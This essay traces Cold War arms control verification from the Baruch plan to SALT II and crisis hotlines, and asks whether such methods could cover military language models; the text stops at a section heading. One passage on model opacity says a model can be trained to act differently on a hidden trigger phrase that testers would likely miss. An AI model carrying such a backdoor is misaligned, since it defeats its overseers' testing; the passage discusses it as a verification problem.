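# Arms control agreements as a way to reduce military opacity, and whether they can cover machine learning systems

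## What arms control makes visible, and what a language model hides

Arms control is cooperation between rival states over the weapons they hold, how they deploy and use them, and what they tell each other about them. It differs from disarmament, which aims for few weapons or none. Most well-known arms control agreements date from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union limited missiles and nuclear tests while they remained enemies. The agreements restrained forces and also reduced opacity, meaning one state's inability to see another's military capabilities, current activities or decision procedures. Armed forces have since begun to use large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, in the staffs and networks that support commanders. It is far from clear whether methods devised for counting missiles can make that software easier for a rival to understand.

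The usual statement of arms control's purpose comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. The book names three interests that enemies share: avoiding a war neither of them wants, holding down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and curtailing "the scope and violence of war in the event it occurs" (quoted in Michael Krepon, *Defining Arms Control*, Arms Control Wonk, 2009). Schelling's essay *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), first published in 1960, argues that this common interest does not depend on trust, and that two sides who openly admit their distrust may find it easier to reach an understanding.

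Schelling began with the advantage of striking first. If each side's missiles can destroy the other's on the ground, each has a reason to fire on a doubtful warning. An agreement that makes both forces harder to destroy weakens that reason, even if the two sides end up with more weapons or spend more money. The agreement doesn't have to be a treaty. Schelling's example was the pause in nuclear testing then in force, for which nobody had signed anything. Each side probably kept to it because it expected the other to resume testing if it did.

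This reasoning applies to wars that nobody wants. Jervis points out in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that wars also start when a state fails to deter an aggressor. He contrasts 1914, when threats and insecurity led to war, with 1939, when war followed British conciliation. If a state has decided to attack, a clearer view of its forces warns other states but does not reassure them.

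### What a rival may be unable to see

A state's capabilities are the weapons it has, including their number, range and location. When a rival cannot establish these, it can end up fighting a war to remove weapons that do not exist, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. Coe and Vaynman (2019) recount in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 and had no such weapons when the United States invaded. American analysts could not see this. Iraq had concealed much of its nuclear work before the 1991 Gulf War, so the lack of direct evidence did not reassure them, and the 2002 intelligence judgement that the programmes continued rested almost entirely on presumption.

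Activities are what forces are doing now. On one reading of July 1914, Russia mobilised its army as a precaution, but German commanders could not tell whether it was preparing to attack, and their own plans depended on acting quickly. Germany declared war two days after the Russian order. Jervis warns that the history is ambiguous and that historians dispute it fiercely, but the mechanism is clear enough. Each side's defensive steps look like the start of an offensive, and each side fears that it will lose if it waits to find out.

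Procedures cover who decides, on what information and how fast. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet crew shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft over Cuba. Jervis writes that a local officer had acted against Moscow's wishes, and that the incident convinced President Kennedy that the situation was too dangerous to continue. Washington could photograph the missile batteries but could not tell from the photographs who had given the order. Kennedy would have had a reason to retaliate if he had mistaken the attack for an escalation ordered by the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

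Satellites and inspectors, the best-known tools of arms control, mostly reveal capabilities, and procedures are much harder to observe. More visibility is not always better. Schelling thought rivals might welcome some secrecy as protection against surprise attack, and suggested they could jointly give up certain kinds of surveillance so that neither could find the other's missiles as they were moved by rail. A missile that nobody can locate is hard to destroy in a first strike, so its owner has less need to fire it early.

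### The transparency-security trade-off

The secrecy that protects a military force also hides cheating on arms control agreements. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman built a general theory on this difficulty. Arming is expensive, so two states should both gain by agreeing on the same balance of power at a lower cost, yet they rarely do. A state can prove that it is complying by letting its rival inspect its forces, but it is deterred by everything else the rival would see. Coe and Vaynman therefore found the common explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete.

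An arms control agreement has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must make detection likely enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement). It must also not reveal so much useful military information that the monitoring side would rather attack or arm itself than keep the agreement (the security requirement). Satellites and spies can sometimes meet the transparency requirement without inspectors. Where they cannot, an agreement is possible only if some level of access satisfies both requirements.

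The transparency requirement has a simple form. If one leaves out the discount on future gains, the Coe and Vaynman condition for honest behaviour is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches the work if it has not yet produced the weapon. The cost of the work is k. G is what the cheating side gains from having the weapon, compared with being caught and punished. S is the total value that the agreement saves the two sides, and therefore the most that the monitoring side can offer as a reward and then withdraw. The left side of the condition is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

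In an invented example, the state of Brenia promises another state, Arland, that it will build no mobile missiles, though it may keep the older launchers hidden around its bases. Let λ be 0.2, S be 50, G be 200 and k be 2. The expected gain from cheating is 0.2 × 200 − 2, or 38. The expected loss reaches 38 when τ is 0.7, so Arland needs at least a 70 per cent chance of catching Brenia building mobile missiles to deter it from cheating. Suppose also that Arland would attack if it could locate more than half of Brenia's permitted launchers.

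Arland's satellites alone catch cheating 40 per cent of the time, which is not enough. But Brenia builds large missiles in a single factory, and inspectors at the factory gate raise the detection rate to 80 per cent while learning the locations of only a tenth of the launchers. The inspections catch enough cheating and reveal few enough launchers for the two states to sign.

Now suppose that the missile becomes small enough to assemble in any workshop on any base. Inspecting the factory gate then does almost nothing to detect cheating, so inspectors have to visit the bases. Each visit raises their chance of detecting cheating, but also the number of launchers they find. By the time that chance reaches 70 per cent, Arland has located 60 per cent of Brenia's launchers. The two states can't reach an agreement, because fewer visits would leave Brenia free to cheat and more would reveal even more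 of its launchers. Both would still prefer an agreement, and neither has changed its intentions.

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse for things that are small, quick to make, spread over many sites or hard to tell from civilian goods, and worse still where the inspected places hold other secrets. They contrast cyber weapons with warships, which are large physical objects that nobody could mistake for civilian ones. A ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs is easier to check than a ban on turning it into bombs, because production needs a few large plants, while the later work is small, fast and easy to pass off as conventional explosives testing.

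Iraq fits the theory closely. The office in charge of concealing the weapons programmes also handled Saddam Hussein's personal security, and he lived in the palaces that were large enough to hide weapons work. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman conclude that he obstructed inspectors to protect his regime, and that American officials took the obstruction for proof of hidden weapons.

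The theory explains timing less well. Jervis credited the arms control successes of the Gorbachev years mainly to changes inside the Soviet Union and much less to technical ingenuity. Vaynman's later work also gives domestic politics a larger part. According to New Books Network's page on *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), she argues that leadership transitions and unrest can create opportunities for agreements. These accounts are compatible with the theory if physical facts determine how much an inspection exposes, while how much a government minds that exposure depends on its politics.

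Politics also affects how much transparency an agreement requires. Governments have to choose a figure like the 70 per cent in the example, because no instrument supplies it. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues this about nuclear testing and applies the argument to AI. Engineers can measure what a sensor will miss, he writes, but governments decide how much of the remaining doubt to accept, and opponents of an agreement can treat any evasion they can imagine as a reason to demand more access.

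### From sensor to order

Decision procedures matter most when the decision is about nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, explains that American doctrine separates two things commentators often confuse. Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of authority over nuclear forces by leaders and commanders, above all the President. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the means of exercising that authority: the sensors, networks, software and procedures, and the people who run them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that NC3 consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

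In the American system a warning becomes an order in roughly these steps:

1. Satellites and radars detect a launch or some other unusual event, and analysts work out what it is and where it is heading.
2. Commanders pass the assessment to the President and connect him with his senior advisers in an emergency conference.
3. The advisers set out the possible responses.
4. The President decides. Nobody else can authorise the use of nuclear weapons.
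5. Staff send the decision to the forces as an emergency action message, with codes that prove it is genuine.
6. Crews carry out the order, and commanders keep control of whatever forces survive.

Harvey (2024), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, groups the same work under four functions: detection, conference, authenticated message and lasting control of the surviving forces. According to the Department of Defense, the briefing in the third step covers the chance of achieving the military aim and the diplomatic, operational and legal consequences. Shanahan notes that the whole sequence may take days or weeks, or only minutes if the President is considering a launch before enemy missiles land. Other nuclear states have different procedures and publish less about them.

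A foreign satellite can find the radars used in the first step, but it cannot record how analysts weigh an ambiguous signal or which options reach the President. Those later steps consist largely of reading, comparing and summarising text, which a language model can do without any change to a building, an antenna or a missile. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), Shanahan argued that the gravest risk may come from AI that shapes what commanders believe and speeds up their decisions, more than from AI with direct authority over the weapons.

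### What a language model is, and why its contents reveal so little

A large language model (LLM) is a machine learning system that produces text, plans or software commands from a prompt, the text someone gives it. The system splits the prompt into tokens (words and fragments of words), turns them into numbers and runs these through a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

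The learned numbers in those multiplications are the weights. They start as random values, and training on enormous quantities of text adjusts them to improve the model's predictions, so no programmer writes them. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and a copy works exactly as well as the original.

Two further steps turn a general model into a working system. The first, fine-tuning, is more training on a smaller set of examples, such as an army's own staff papers. It changes the values of the weights but normally not their number, so a cautious version of a model and an aggressive one can be files of the same size and structure. Developers may also connect the model to tools. On its own a model only produces text, but the software around it can treat part of that text as a command to search a database, run a program or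 send a message. One office might therefore use a model to draft memos while another uses the same weights to direct a surveillance drone.

An inspector with the source code of an ordinary warning program could find the line that raises an alarm when two sensors agree. A language model's weights contain no such line. Whatever makes its responses cautious or rash is spread over a vast number of values, each of which also contributes to answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers can now identify some internal patterns that correspond to particular concepts, and can change a model's behaviour by strengthening or suppressing them. They cannot yet fully predict from the weights how a large model will respond to a new prompt. A model's opacity is this inability to tell from its contents what it will do, and it affects the owner as well as the rival. A general who knows the range of a missile has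 only a file and some test results from which to judge a model.

Tests help, but they cover very few of the prompts a model could receive. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 to the power of 500 possible prompts of 100 tokens, so testers can only sample, and a nuclear crisis is unlike most of what they would sample. Shanahan adds that there have been so few real crises that models have little to learn from. A developer can also train a model to behave differently when a certain phrase appears, and a tester who doesn't know the phrase is unlikely to find it. Even someone who knew all the weights would still not know the standing instructions, documents and tool permissions that shape each answer, which an operator can change in minutes.

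In 2025 Shanahan judged that year's models too brittle, skewed and opaque to trust with intelligence analysis for nuclear decisions. Models have become far more capable since then, which matters more for the brittleness than for the opacity. Opacity is the harder problem for an arms control inspector, and it makes the trade-off between verification and security unusually severe. A state that handed over its weights would give its rival the model itself and let the rival search the copy for inputs that mislead it. The rival would still not know how the original behaves with the instructions and tools on the first state's network.

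## From refused inspections to limits that satellites could check, 1946–1979

The first proposals to control nuclear weapons depended on inspectors, and the Soviet Union would not let them in. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage the dangerous parts of atomic energy and inspect the rest. Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules, and the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working.

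Baruch took much of this from the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which a board of American consultants had written that spring. They warned that inspection alone could not safeguard "an otherwise uncontrolled exploitation of atomic energy by national governments" (quoted in Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*). The same plants can serve power stations and bombs, so if governments ran them, inspectors would have to work out what each government meant to do with the material. If only the authority could own such plants, any plant in a government's hands would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

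The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted states to ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks first, and to settle the controls afterwards. Moscow was secretly building its own bomb. Under the American plan, inspectors would have found that work early, while the United States would have kept its bombs until the last stage and its knowledge of how to build them permanently. The commission kept arguing about where inspectors could go and what they could measure until 1949, the year of the first Soviet test, and the United Nations dissolved it in 1952.

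President Eisenhower made a narrower offer at the Geneva summit in July 1955. Under his Open Skies proposal, the two countries would exchange plans of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them, so that neither could secretly prepare a surprise attack. Khrushchev called it espionage. He had a point, because American planners knew little about where Soviet bases and factories were, and photographs showing that an airfield was quiet would also show where to bomb it. Soviet planners stood to gain much less, because they could already learn a good deal about the United States from published maps and newspapers. This was an early form of the transparency-security trade-off, and the security risk fell mostly on the Soviet Union. A year later the United States began flying U-2s over the Soviet Union without permission.

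### Seven inspections or three

Disputes over inspection also prevented a complete ban on nuclear tests. An atmospheric test scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect outside the tester's borders. An underground test mostly produces a tremor, and seismologists in the early 1960s could not always tell a small explosion from a small earthquake. The United States therefore wanted the right to send inspectors to suspicious sites. It first asked for about twenty visits a year and later lowered its request to seven, but Khrushchev would accept no more than two or three.

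An invented example shows roughly how much the difference between seven inspections and three mattered. If instruments recorded 70 doubtful tremors in the Soviet Union each year and inspectors picked among them at random, seven visits would give them a 10 per cent chance of reaching any particular one, and three visits about 4 per cent. They would do better by going to the most suspicious tremors, but under either quota they would still be far from certain of reaching a given one. The dispute over the quota was mostly about how much access Moscow would tolerate and how little the American Senate would accept. Khrushchev thought he had already made a large concession by agreeing to admit any inspectors at all.

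The United States and the Soviet Union gave up on banning underground tests. In August 1963, a few weeks after agreeing to set up a hotline, they signed a treaty with Britain that bans tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Mayhew and colleagues note that the parties checked compliance only with their own instruments. Underground tests, which could not be reliably detected from outside, continued.

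One early agreement, the Antarctic Treaty, allowed almost unlimited inspection. Twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed it in December 1959. It bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests on the continent, and nuclear explosions of any kind. Article VII lets observers from those states enter every station and installation at any time and inspect from the air. This was easy to accept because nobody had forces in Antarctica. An observer could find a violation there but could learn nothing that would help in an attack on Moscow or Washington. The treaty also set aside the dispute over who owned the territory, which might otherwise have made observers unwelcome.

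### What satellites changed

Soviet air defences shot down a U-2 over the Urals in May 1960. Three months later American crews recovered the first film from a Corona reconnaissance satellite. The Soviet Union protested against spying from space, but it had its own photographic satellites from 1962 and soon dropped its objections.

To reach an agreement under Open Skies, a government would have had to expose its territory. By the late 1960s, satellites had photographed the missile fields anyway. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's theory, a treaty that relied on those photographs could raise the chance of detecting a violation while exposing little more than the satellites already had.

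They could do this only for certain objects. A silo for an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) begins as a large hole, with roads, fences and construction equipment around it. The work takes many months, so a few cloudy weeks do not matter much, and the finished silo cannot move. Ballistic missile submarines are built in a small number of shipyards and return to known ports. Analysts could count both in one set of photographs and again in the next.

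The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969, produced two agreements whose limits satellites could check. Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed both in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for those missiles. Neither provided for inspections. Baker (2023) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the two states checked treaties of this type with satellites "and presumably spies".

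### The rules of 1972

The agreements call the method "national technical means of verification" and never define it. In practice the phrase covers a state's own satellites, radars and listening stations. Article XII of the ABM Treaty, whose text is in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), has three paragraphs on it, and Article V of the Interim Agreement repeats them almost word for word:

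1. Each party uses its national technical means to check the other, in a manner consistent with international law.
2. Neither party interferes with the other's means while they are doing this. Destroying or blinding a satellite would therefore break the treaty.
3. Neither party uses deliberate concealment that impedes the checking. Existing construction and overhaul practices may continue, so a shipyard that already worked under a roof could keep the roof.

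Garwin and Sagdeev, an American and a Soviet physicist, credit the ABM Treaty with setting the precedent of openly accepting satellite surveillance and banning interference with it. Although Khrushchev had called aerial photography espionage, his successors agreed not to obstruct photography from orbit. The concealment rule's exception for existing practices worried the American delegation, which stated separately that the rule mattered particularly where crews fitted out or berthed submarines.

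The drafters then chose limits that satellite cameras could check. The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a missile field, with no more than 100 launchers in each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area. The treaty also restricted the large radars that guide the interceptors, which are slow to build and hard to hide, and banned mobile, sea-based, air-based and space-based systems. A separate understanding dealt with defences based on new physical principles.

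The Interim Agreement was meant to last five years. According to the commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), the United States had 1,054 ICBM launchers at the time and the Soviet Union an estimated 1,618, counting those under construction. Article I forbids both countries to start building more fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. The agreement limits launchers, meaning silos on land and tubes on submarines, but sets no ceiling on missiles or warheads.

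The rule for submarines was more complicated. The United States could go from 656 missile tubes to 710 and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, but each had to dismantle an older launcher for every tube it added. The Soviet figures declared in 1979 reflect this exchange. They were 950 tubes, exactly the ceiling, and 1,398 ICBM launchers, 220 fewer than the United States had estimated in 1972.

This scheme did not cover mobile missiles. The United States wanted to ban them because they would be hard to verify, but the Soviet Union refused. The Americans dropped the demand and issued a non-binding statement that deploying mobile ICBMs would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The agreement also forbids turning silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but the two delegations could not agree on how big a "heavy" missile was. They did agree that modernisation would not enlarge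 a silo's dimensions by more than 10 to 15 per cent, which an analyst could at least try to measure.

### Where the two sides raised their doubts

A photograph can show a new hole in the ground but not what the hole is for. Article XIII of the ABM Treaty set up the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could ask about ambiguous situations and volunteer information to resolve them. Its American commissioner, Robert Buchheim, described its work at a closed hearing, published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). When American intelligence agencies found that something doubtful had happened or might have happened, officials studied the evidence, and the commissioner then raised the question with his Soviet counterpart for discussion. The commission met in private and could publish its proceedings only if both commissioners agreed.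 Buchheim thought this privacy made the exchanges more candid, though he admitted that it conflicted with the American preference for openness. By September 1979 the commission was in its sixteenth session.

One early dispute shows what consultation could add to a photograph. In 1973 American analysts noticed silos of an unfamiliar design being built at Soviet missile fields. If these were for missiles, they broke the freeze. The Soviet side replied that they were protected posts for launch crews. After gathering more intelligence, the United States accepted this explanation and closed the matter in 1977. Soviet officials also objected to the shelters that American crews had put over Minuteman silos during construction, and the Americans later made the shelters smaller.

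The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, written before the next treaty was complete, set out allegations that Moscow had violated the 1972 agreements or come close to it, and that it was developing ways to hamper American monitoring. The commission could get an explanation but had no power to settle such a charge, so each government had to decide whether to believe the explanation.

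### SALT II and the missile with several warheads

Limiting launchers had a serious weakness. In the 1970s both countries were fitting missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), warheads that one missile releases towards separate targets. A silo looks much the same from above whether its missile carries one warhead or ten. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) quotes American commentators from the late 1970s, who often assumed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 per cent of American ICBMs by firing as few as 210 of its own 1,400. With ten warheads each, 210 missiles carry 2,100, almost exactly two for every American silo. The article disputes that the danger was real, but a freeze on silos did nothing to prevent it.

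SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979, tried to control these missiles without anyone opening one. The American Presidency Project's text of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* sets nested limits. Each side could have 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. Of these, no more than 1,320 could be MIRVed missile launchers or bombers with long-range cruise missiles, no more than 1,200 could be MIRVed launchers, and no more than 820 could be MIRVed launchers on land. The Soviet Union declared 2,504 launchers and bombers on the day of signature, so it would have had to scrap 254 to meet the lower limit.

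To apply the ceilings the two sides needed counting rules, agreed conventions that assign a number to something visible in place of something hidden.

| What an analyst could not see | What the two sides counted instead |
|---|---|
| Whether a particular missile carries MIRVs | Whether any missile of that type has flown a test with them |
| Which missile is inside a silo | Whether any launcher of that type has been used to develop and test a MIRVed missile |
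| How many warheads a missile carries | The largest number tested on that type, which became its maximum |
| How many cruise missiles a bomber is carrying today | The largest number that any bomber of that type is equipped to carry |

Flight tests made a state's missiles harder to keep secret. No military would trust a new missile it had never flown, and radars and ships outside the country could track the flight. The American Presidency Project text lists the number of warheads tested on each type of missile: ten for the Soviet SS-18, six for the SS-19, four for the SS-17, and fourteen for the American Poseidon.

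A country might test a missile's ability to release twelve warheads by having it go through twelve release manoeuvres while carrying only ten. To prevent this, the drafters of the agreed statements counted every aiming and releasing manoeuvre, whether or not a warhead came off, and the total could not exceed the maximum number of warheads for that type of missile. The rule in effect limited how the missile's guidance program could be tested, and foreign observers could check compliance only because the missile had to perform the manoeuvres in flight, where they could be observed.

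SALT II also closed some of the gaps left by the 1972 agreements. It defined a heavy missile as anything heavier than the SS-19, the largest light missile then in service. It limited the growth of a silo to 32 per cent by volume, which is the result of widening a cylinder by 15 per cent, the upper limit of the 1972 understanding. It banned shelters over silos if they impeded verification. The Soviet Union also formally agreed to figures for its own strategic forces for the first time; in 1972 the Americans had used their own estimates.

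### Observable differences and coded signals

Some weapons looked too similar to tell apart in photographs, so the treaty required their owner to make them look different. An aircraft of a bomber type was left out of the count only if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features showing that it could not do a bomber's job. For instance, a tanker without bomb-bay doors cannot drop bombs. The Soviet Union had 31 tankers built as Myasishchev bombers and agreed to alter them within six months of the treaty taking effect.

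Existing bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles needed only some external difference from those that did not. The United States later gave its cruise-missile B-52Gs a curved fairing where the wing meets the body, so that Soviet analysts could tell them apart from other B-52Gs. New or rebuilt silos for MIRVed missiles also had to look different from silos for other missiles. These rules went considerably further than those of 1972, when the two sides had only promised not to hide things.

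The harder argument was about telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. Engineers use it to find out why a missile failed, but foreign listening stations could also use it to estimate the missile's weight and how it released its warheads. SALT II depended on such estimates. It allowed each side only one new type of ICBM, and counted a missile as new if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight (roughly, the weight of what it delivers) differed from an existing type by more than five per cent.

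The treaty let each side encrypt its telemetry, except where doing so impeded verification. This rule was vague, but the vagueness was hard to avoid. To complain about a particular encrypted signal, the United States would have had to explain why it needed that signal. That would have told Moscow how much the United States could learn from the other signals, which Washington wanted to keep secret. After the Iranian revolution, the United States had also just lost its listening posts near the Soviet test ranges, and opponents of the treaty emphasized this loss.

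The Senate never voted on SALT II. The Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* records that Carter asked for a delay on 3 January 1980, days after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. Carter and then Ronald Reagan said the United States would keep to the terms if the Soviet Union did. This arrangement lasted until 1986, although each side accused the other of breaches.

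### Counting the launchers at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The rule about launcher types nearly failed because of two missile fields in Ukraine. Fred Iklé described the problem to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in the autumn of 1976, in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*. The two fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, had 180 launchers, all of the type American analysts associated with the MIRVed SS-19. Intelligence indicated that some held SS-19s and others held the older SS-11, which had no MIRVs, but there was "no hard evidence on the mix". The Soviet negotiators said most of the missiles were SS-11s and wanted the two fields treated as a special case.

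They did not get their exemption. A common understanding attached to SALT II includes every ICBM launcher in the two areas in the MIRV totals. The effect is easiest to follow with numbers:

- On 18 June 1979 the Soviet Union declared 608 launchers for MIRVed ICBMs. With all 180 included, 428 of these were elsewhere.
- The true number of silos with MIRVed missiles could therefore have been anything from 428 to 608, depending on what was inside the 180.
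- Suppose that 60 of them held SS-19s and 120 held SS-11s. The true number would then be 488.
- The treaty number is still 608. Under the ceiling of 820 the Soviet Union could add 212 more, where an exact count would have allowed 332.

The split of 60 and 120 is an assumption, since Iklé had none to report. It is consistent with what the Soviet negotiators said about the majority, and with an American intelligence estimate on The Black Vault, a private archive of declassified documents, that put 120 SS-11 launchers at the two fields in October 1972. The rule works with any split, so it did not require American analysts to know the real one or Soviet commanders to reveal it.

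In this example the Soviet Union loses 120 places under the ceiling because its silos looked alike. It could have avoided such losses in future by building silos that looked different. An exact count would have required inspectors to look inside, and the Soviet Union did not allow them at its missile bases until the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The rule is also safe for the other side, because it can overcount but not undercount. At six warheads per SS-19, the 180 launchers could have held up to 1,080 warheads, and the ceiling allowed for all of them.

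### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The best-known test of the 1972 method came in 1983, when American satellites photographed a very large radar under construction near Yeniseysk, in the Krasnoyarsk region of Siberia. Article VI of the ABM Treaty allowed new radars for early warning of missile attack only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. A radar deep inside the country could also help guide interceptors, and because it takes years to build, it might be the first sign of a nationwide defence. The Yeniseysk radar was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia.

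The Soviet government said that the station was for tracking objects in space. An agreed interpretation of 1972 exempted space-tracking radars from the limits on large radars, so the same building in the same place could be legal or illegal depending on its purpose. American analysts pointed out that it closely resembled Soviet early-warning radars elsewhere and was badly placed for watching satellites. The Standing Consultative Commission discussed it without result. In 1987 Moscow let a group of American congressmen walk around the unfinished site, and in October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the station violated the treaty. The Soviet Union dismantled it before it had ever operated.

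This was a success for detection. Satellites found the violation before the radar could operate, and analysts could measure its location and direction against the treaty's rule. Getting an admission took six more years and a change of leadership in Moscow. The case is weak evidence that satellites can detect smaller objects, because the receiver building alone was about as tall as a 25-storey block.

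### What satellites could not show

Satellites still could not see how many warheads a particular missile carried. A counting rule limited that number only if the missile's owner obeyed it. The United States had tested its Minuteman III with seven warheads but deployed it with three, and it promised in SALT II to stay at three. Loading seven onto the missile in each of the 550 launchers would have added 2,200 warheads without changing how the silos looked in a photograph.

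SALT II also put no overall limit on how many missiles a country could keep in depots, though it banned systems for reloading silos quickly and the storage of spare missiles at launch sites. The Soviet Union promised not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16, a light missile suited to mobile launchers, or to make its third stage. Satellites could watch for tests and deployments, but they could not see what was being made inside factories.

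Sometimes the negotiators had nothing visible to count and settled for a promise. They disagreed about whether the Soviet Backfire bomber could reach the United States, which depended partly on whether its crews refuelled in the air. Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not give the aircraft the ability to reach the United States, and confirmed that production would not exceed 30 a year. Carter said he was entering the agreement on the basis of these commitments.

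Software and orders were even harder to observe. Telemetry and radar could reveal something about how a guidance program behaved, but only during a test flight. Once the missile was in its silo, technicians could load new targets into its computer without moving anything outside. Commanders could also change the launch crews' instructions without any visible sign, including who could order them to fire and how long they should wait for confirmation. SALT did not limit any of this, and a correct count of all 1,398 Soviet ICBM launchers would not have revealed it.

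## Agreements that made conduct readable, 1963–2000

During the SALT negotiations over launchers, American and Soviet officials also signed agreements that did not limit weapons. These confidence-building measures required each side to announce certain activities, follow rules of behaviour or keep a line of communication open. A missile test, a large exercise or a bomber flying low over a ship can look like the start of an attack, but a rival who knows what to expect is less likely to misread it.

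When states agree to announce their military exercises, much of the information comes from the exercises they fail to announce. Suppose that one large exercise in 1,000 is cover for an attack, that two states announce 98 per cent of their harmless exercises, and that an attacker has an even chance of announcing its exercise as camouflage. An announced exercise then has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of hiding an attack, and an unannounced one has about a 1 in 40 chance. A notice is only slightly reassuring, because an attacker can easily send a false one. A missing notice is a much stronger warning, as long as harmless exercises rarely go unannounced and the notices reach the people who are watching.

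### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev's letter of 26 October 1962 took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy. That December the United States proposed a direct link between the capitals. The Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963 (Stanley Center, 2020), and the two governments signed a memorandum in Geneva on 20 June. Kennedy (1963) said that day that the agreement would help reduce the risk of war "occurring by accident or miscalculation".

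Each government had to keep its end of the hotline working continuously and deliver messages promptly to its leader. The link consisted of two telegraph circuits, one by transatlantic cable and one by radio, as the Atomic Archive notes, rather than the red telephone shown in films. Written messages gave translators more time and reduced the risk of mishearing. According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, American officials wanted to reserve the link for military crises that moved too fast for normal diplomacy, but saw no need to list the situations in advance.

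The hotline's first serious use came in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American carrier aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Soviet officers who saw those aircraft on radar might otherwise have concluded that the United States was joining the war. Two days later Kosygin warned that Moscow might act militarily unless Israel stopped fighting in Syria. Johnson's advisers moved the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast and deliberately left this out of the reply. They expected the Soviet ships shadowing the fleet to report the turn, and wanted Moscow to draw its own conclusion.

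In the October 1973 war Brezhnev used the hotline to complain that Israel was breaking a ceasefire. On the night of 24 October, after he threatened to send troops to Egypt unilaterally, American officials raised the alert level of their forces worldwide, including nuclear forces, and did not explain this to Moscow. Soviet leaders learned of the alert from their own intelligence and the news, were puzzled, and chose not to raise their own alert level in return. The two wars show that the hotline could clear up a misunderstanding within an hour or so if a leader wanted it to, but neither side was obliged to use it, and ambiguity sometimes suited them.

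### Accidents and false alarms

On 30 September 1971 the two governments signed an agreement about a different danger. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* describes it as a malfunction, a human error, a misinterpreted incident or an unauthorised act that might start a nuclear war. The agreement, usually called the Accidents Measures Agreement, has these main duties:

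- Under Article 1, each party maintains and improves its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use "as it deems necessary".
- Under Article 2, it immediately reports any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war.
- Under Article 3, it immediately reports if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems, where this could create a risk of war.
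- Under Article 4, it gives advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond its territory in the other party's direction.

Article 1 is the only article that deals with how a state controls its weapons, and it leaves the judgement entirely to that state. Neither government has to tell the other what its safeguards are, or that it has changed them.

An American false alarm exposed another gap. On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack because training data had got into the live warning system's computers. Officers checked the satellites and radars, found nothing and stood the forces down within minutes. The Soviet government learned of it from the press, and Brezhnev sent Carter a letter of complaint. It is arguable whether Article 3 applied, since the sensors had detected no object and nobody had interfered with them.

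### Ships, aircraft and command networks

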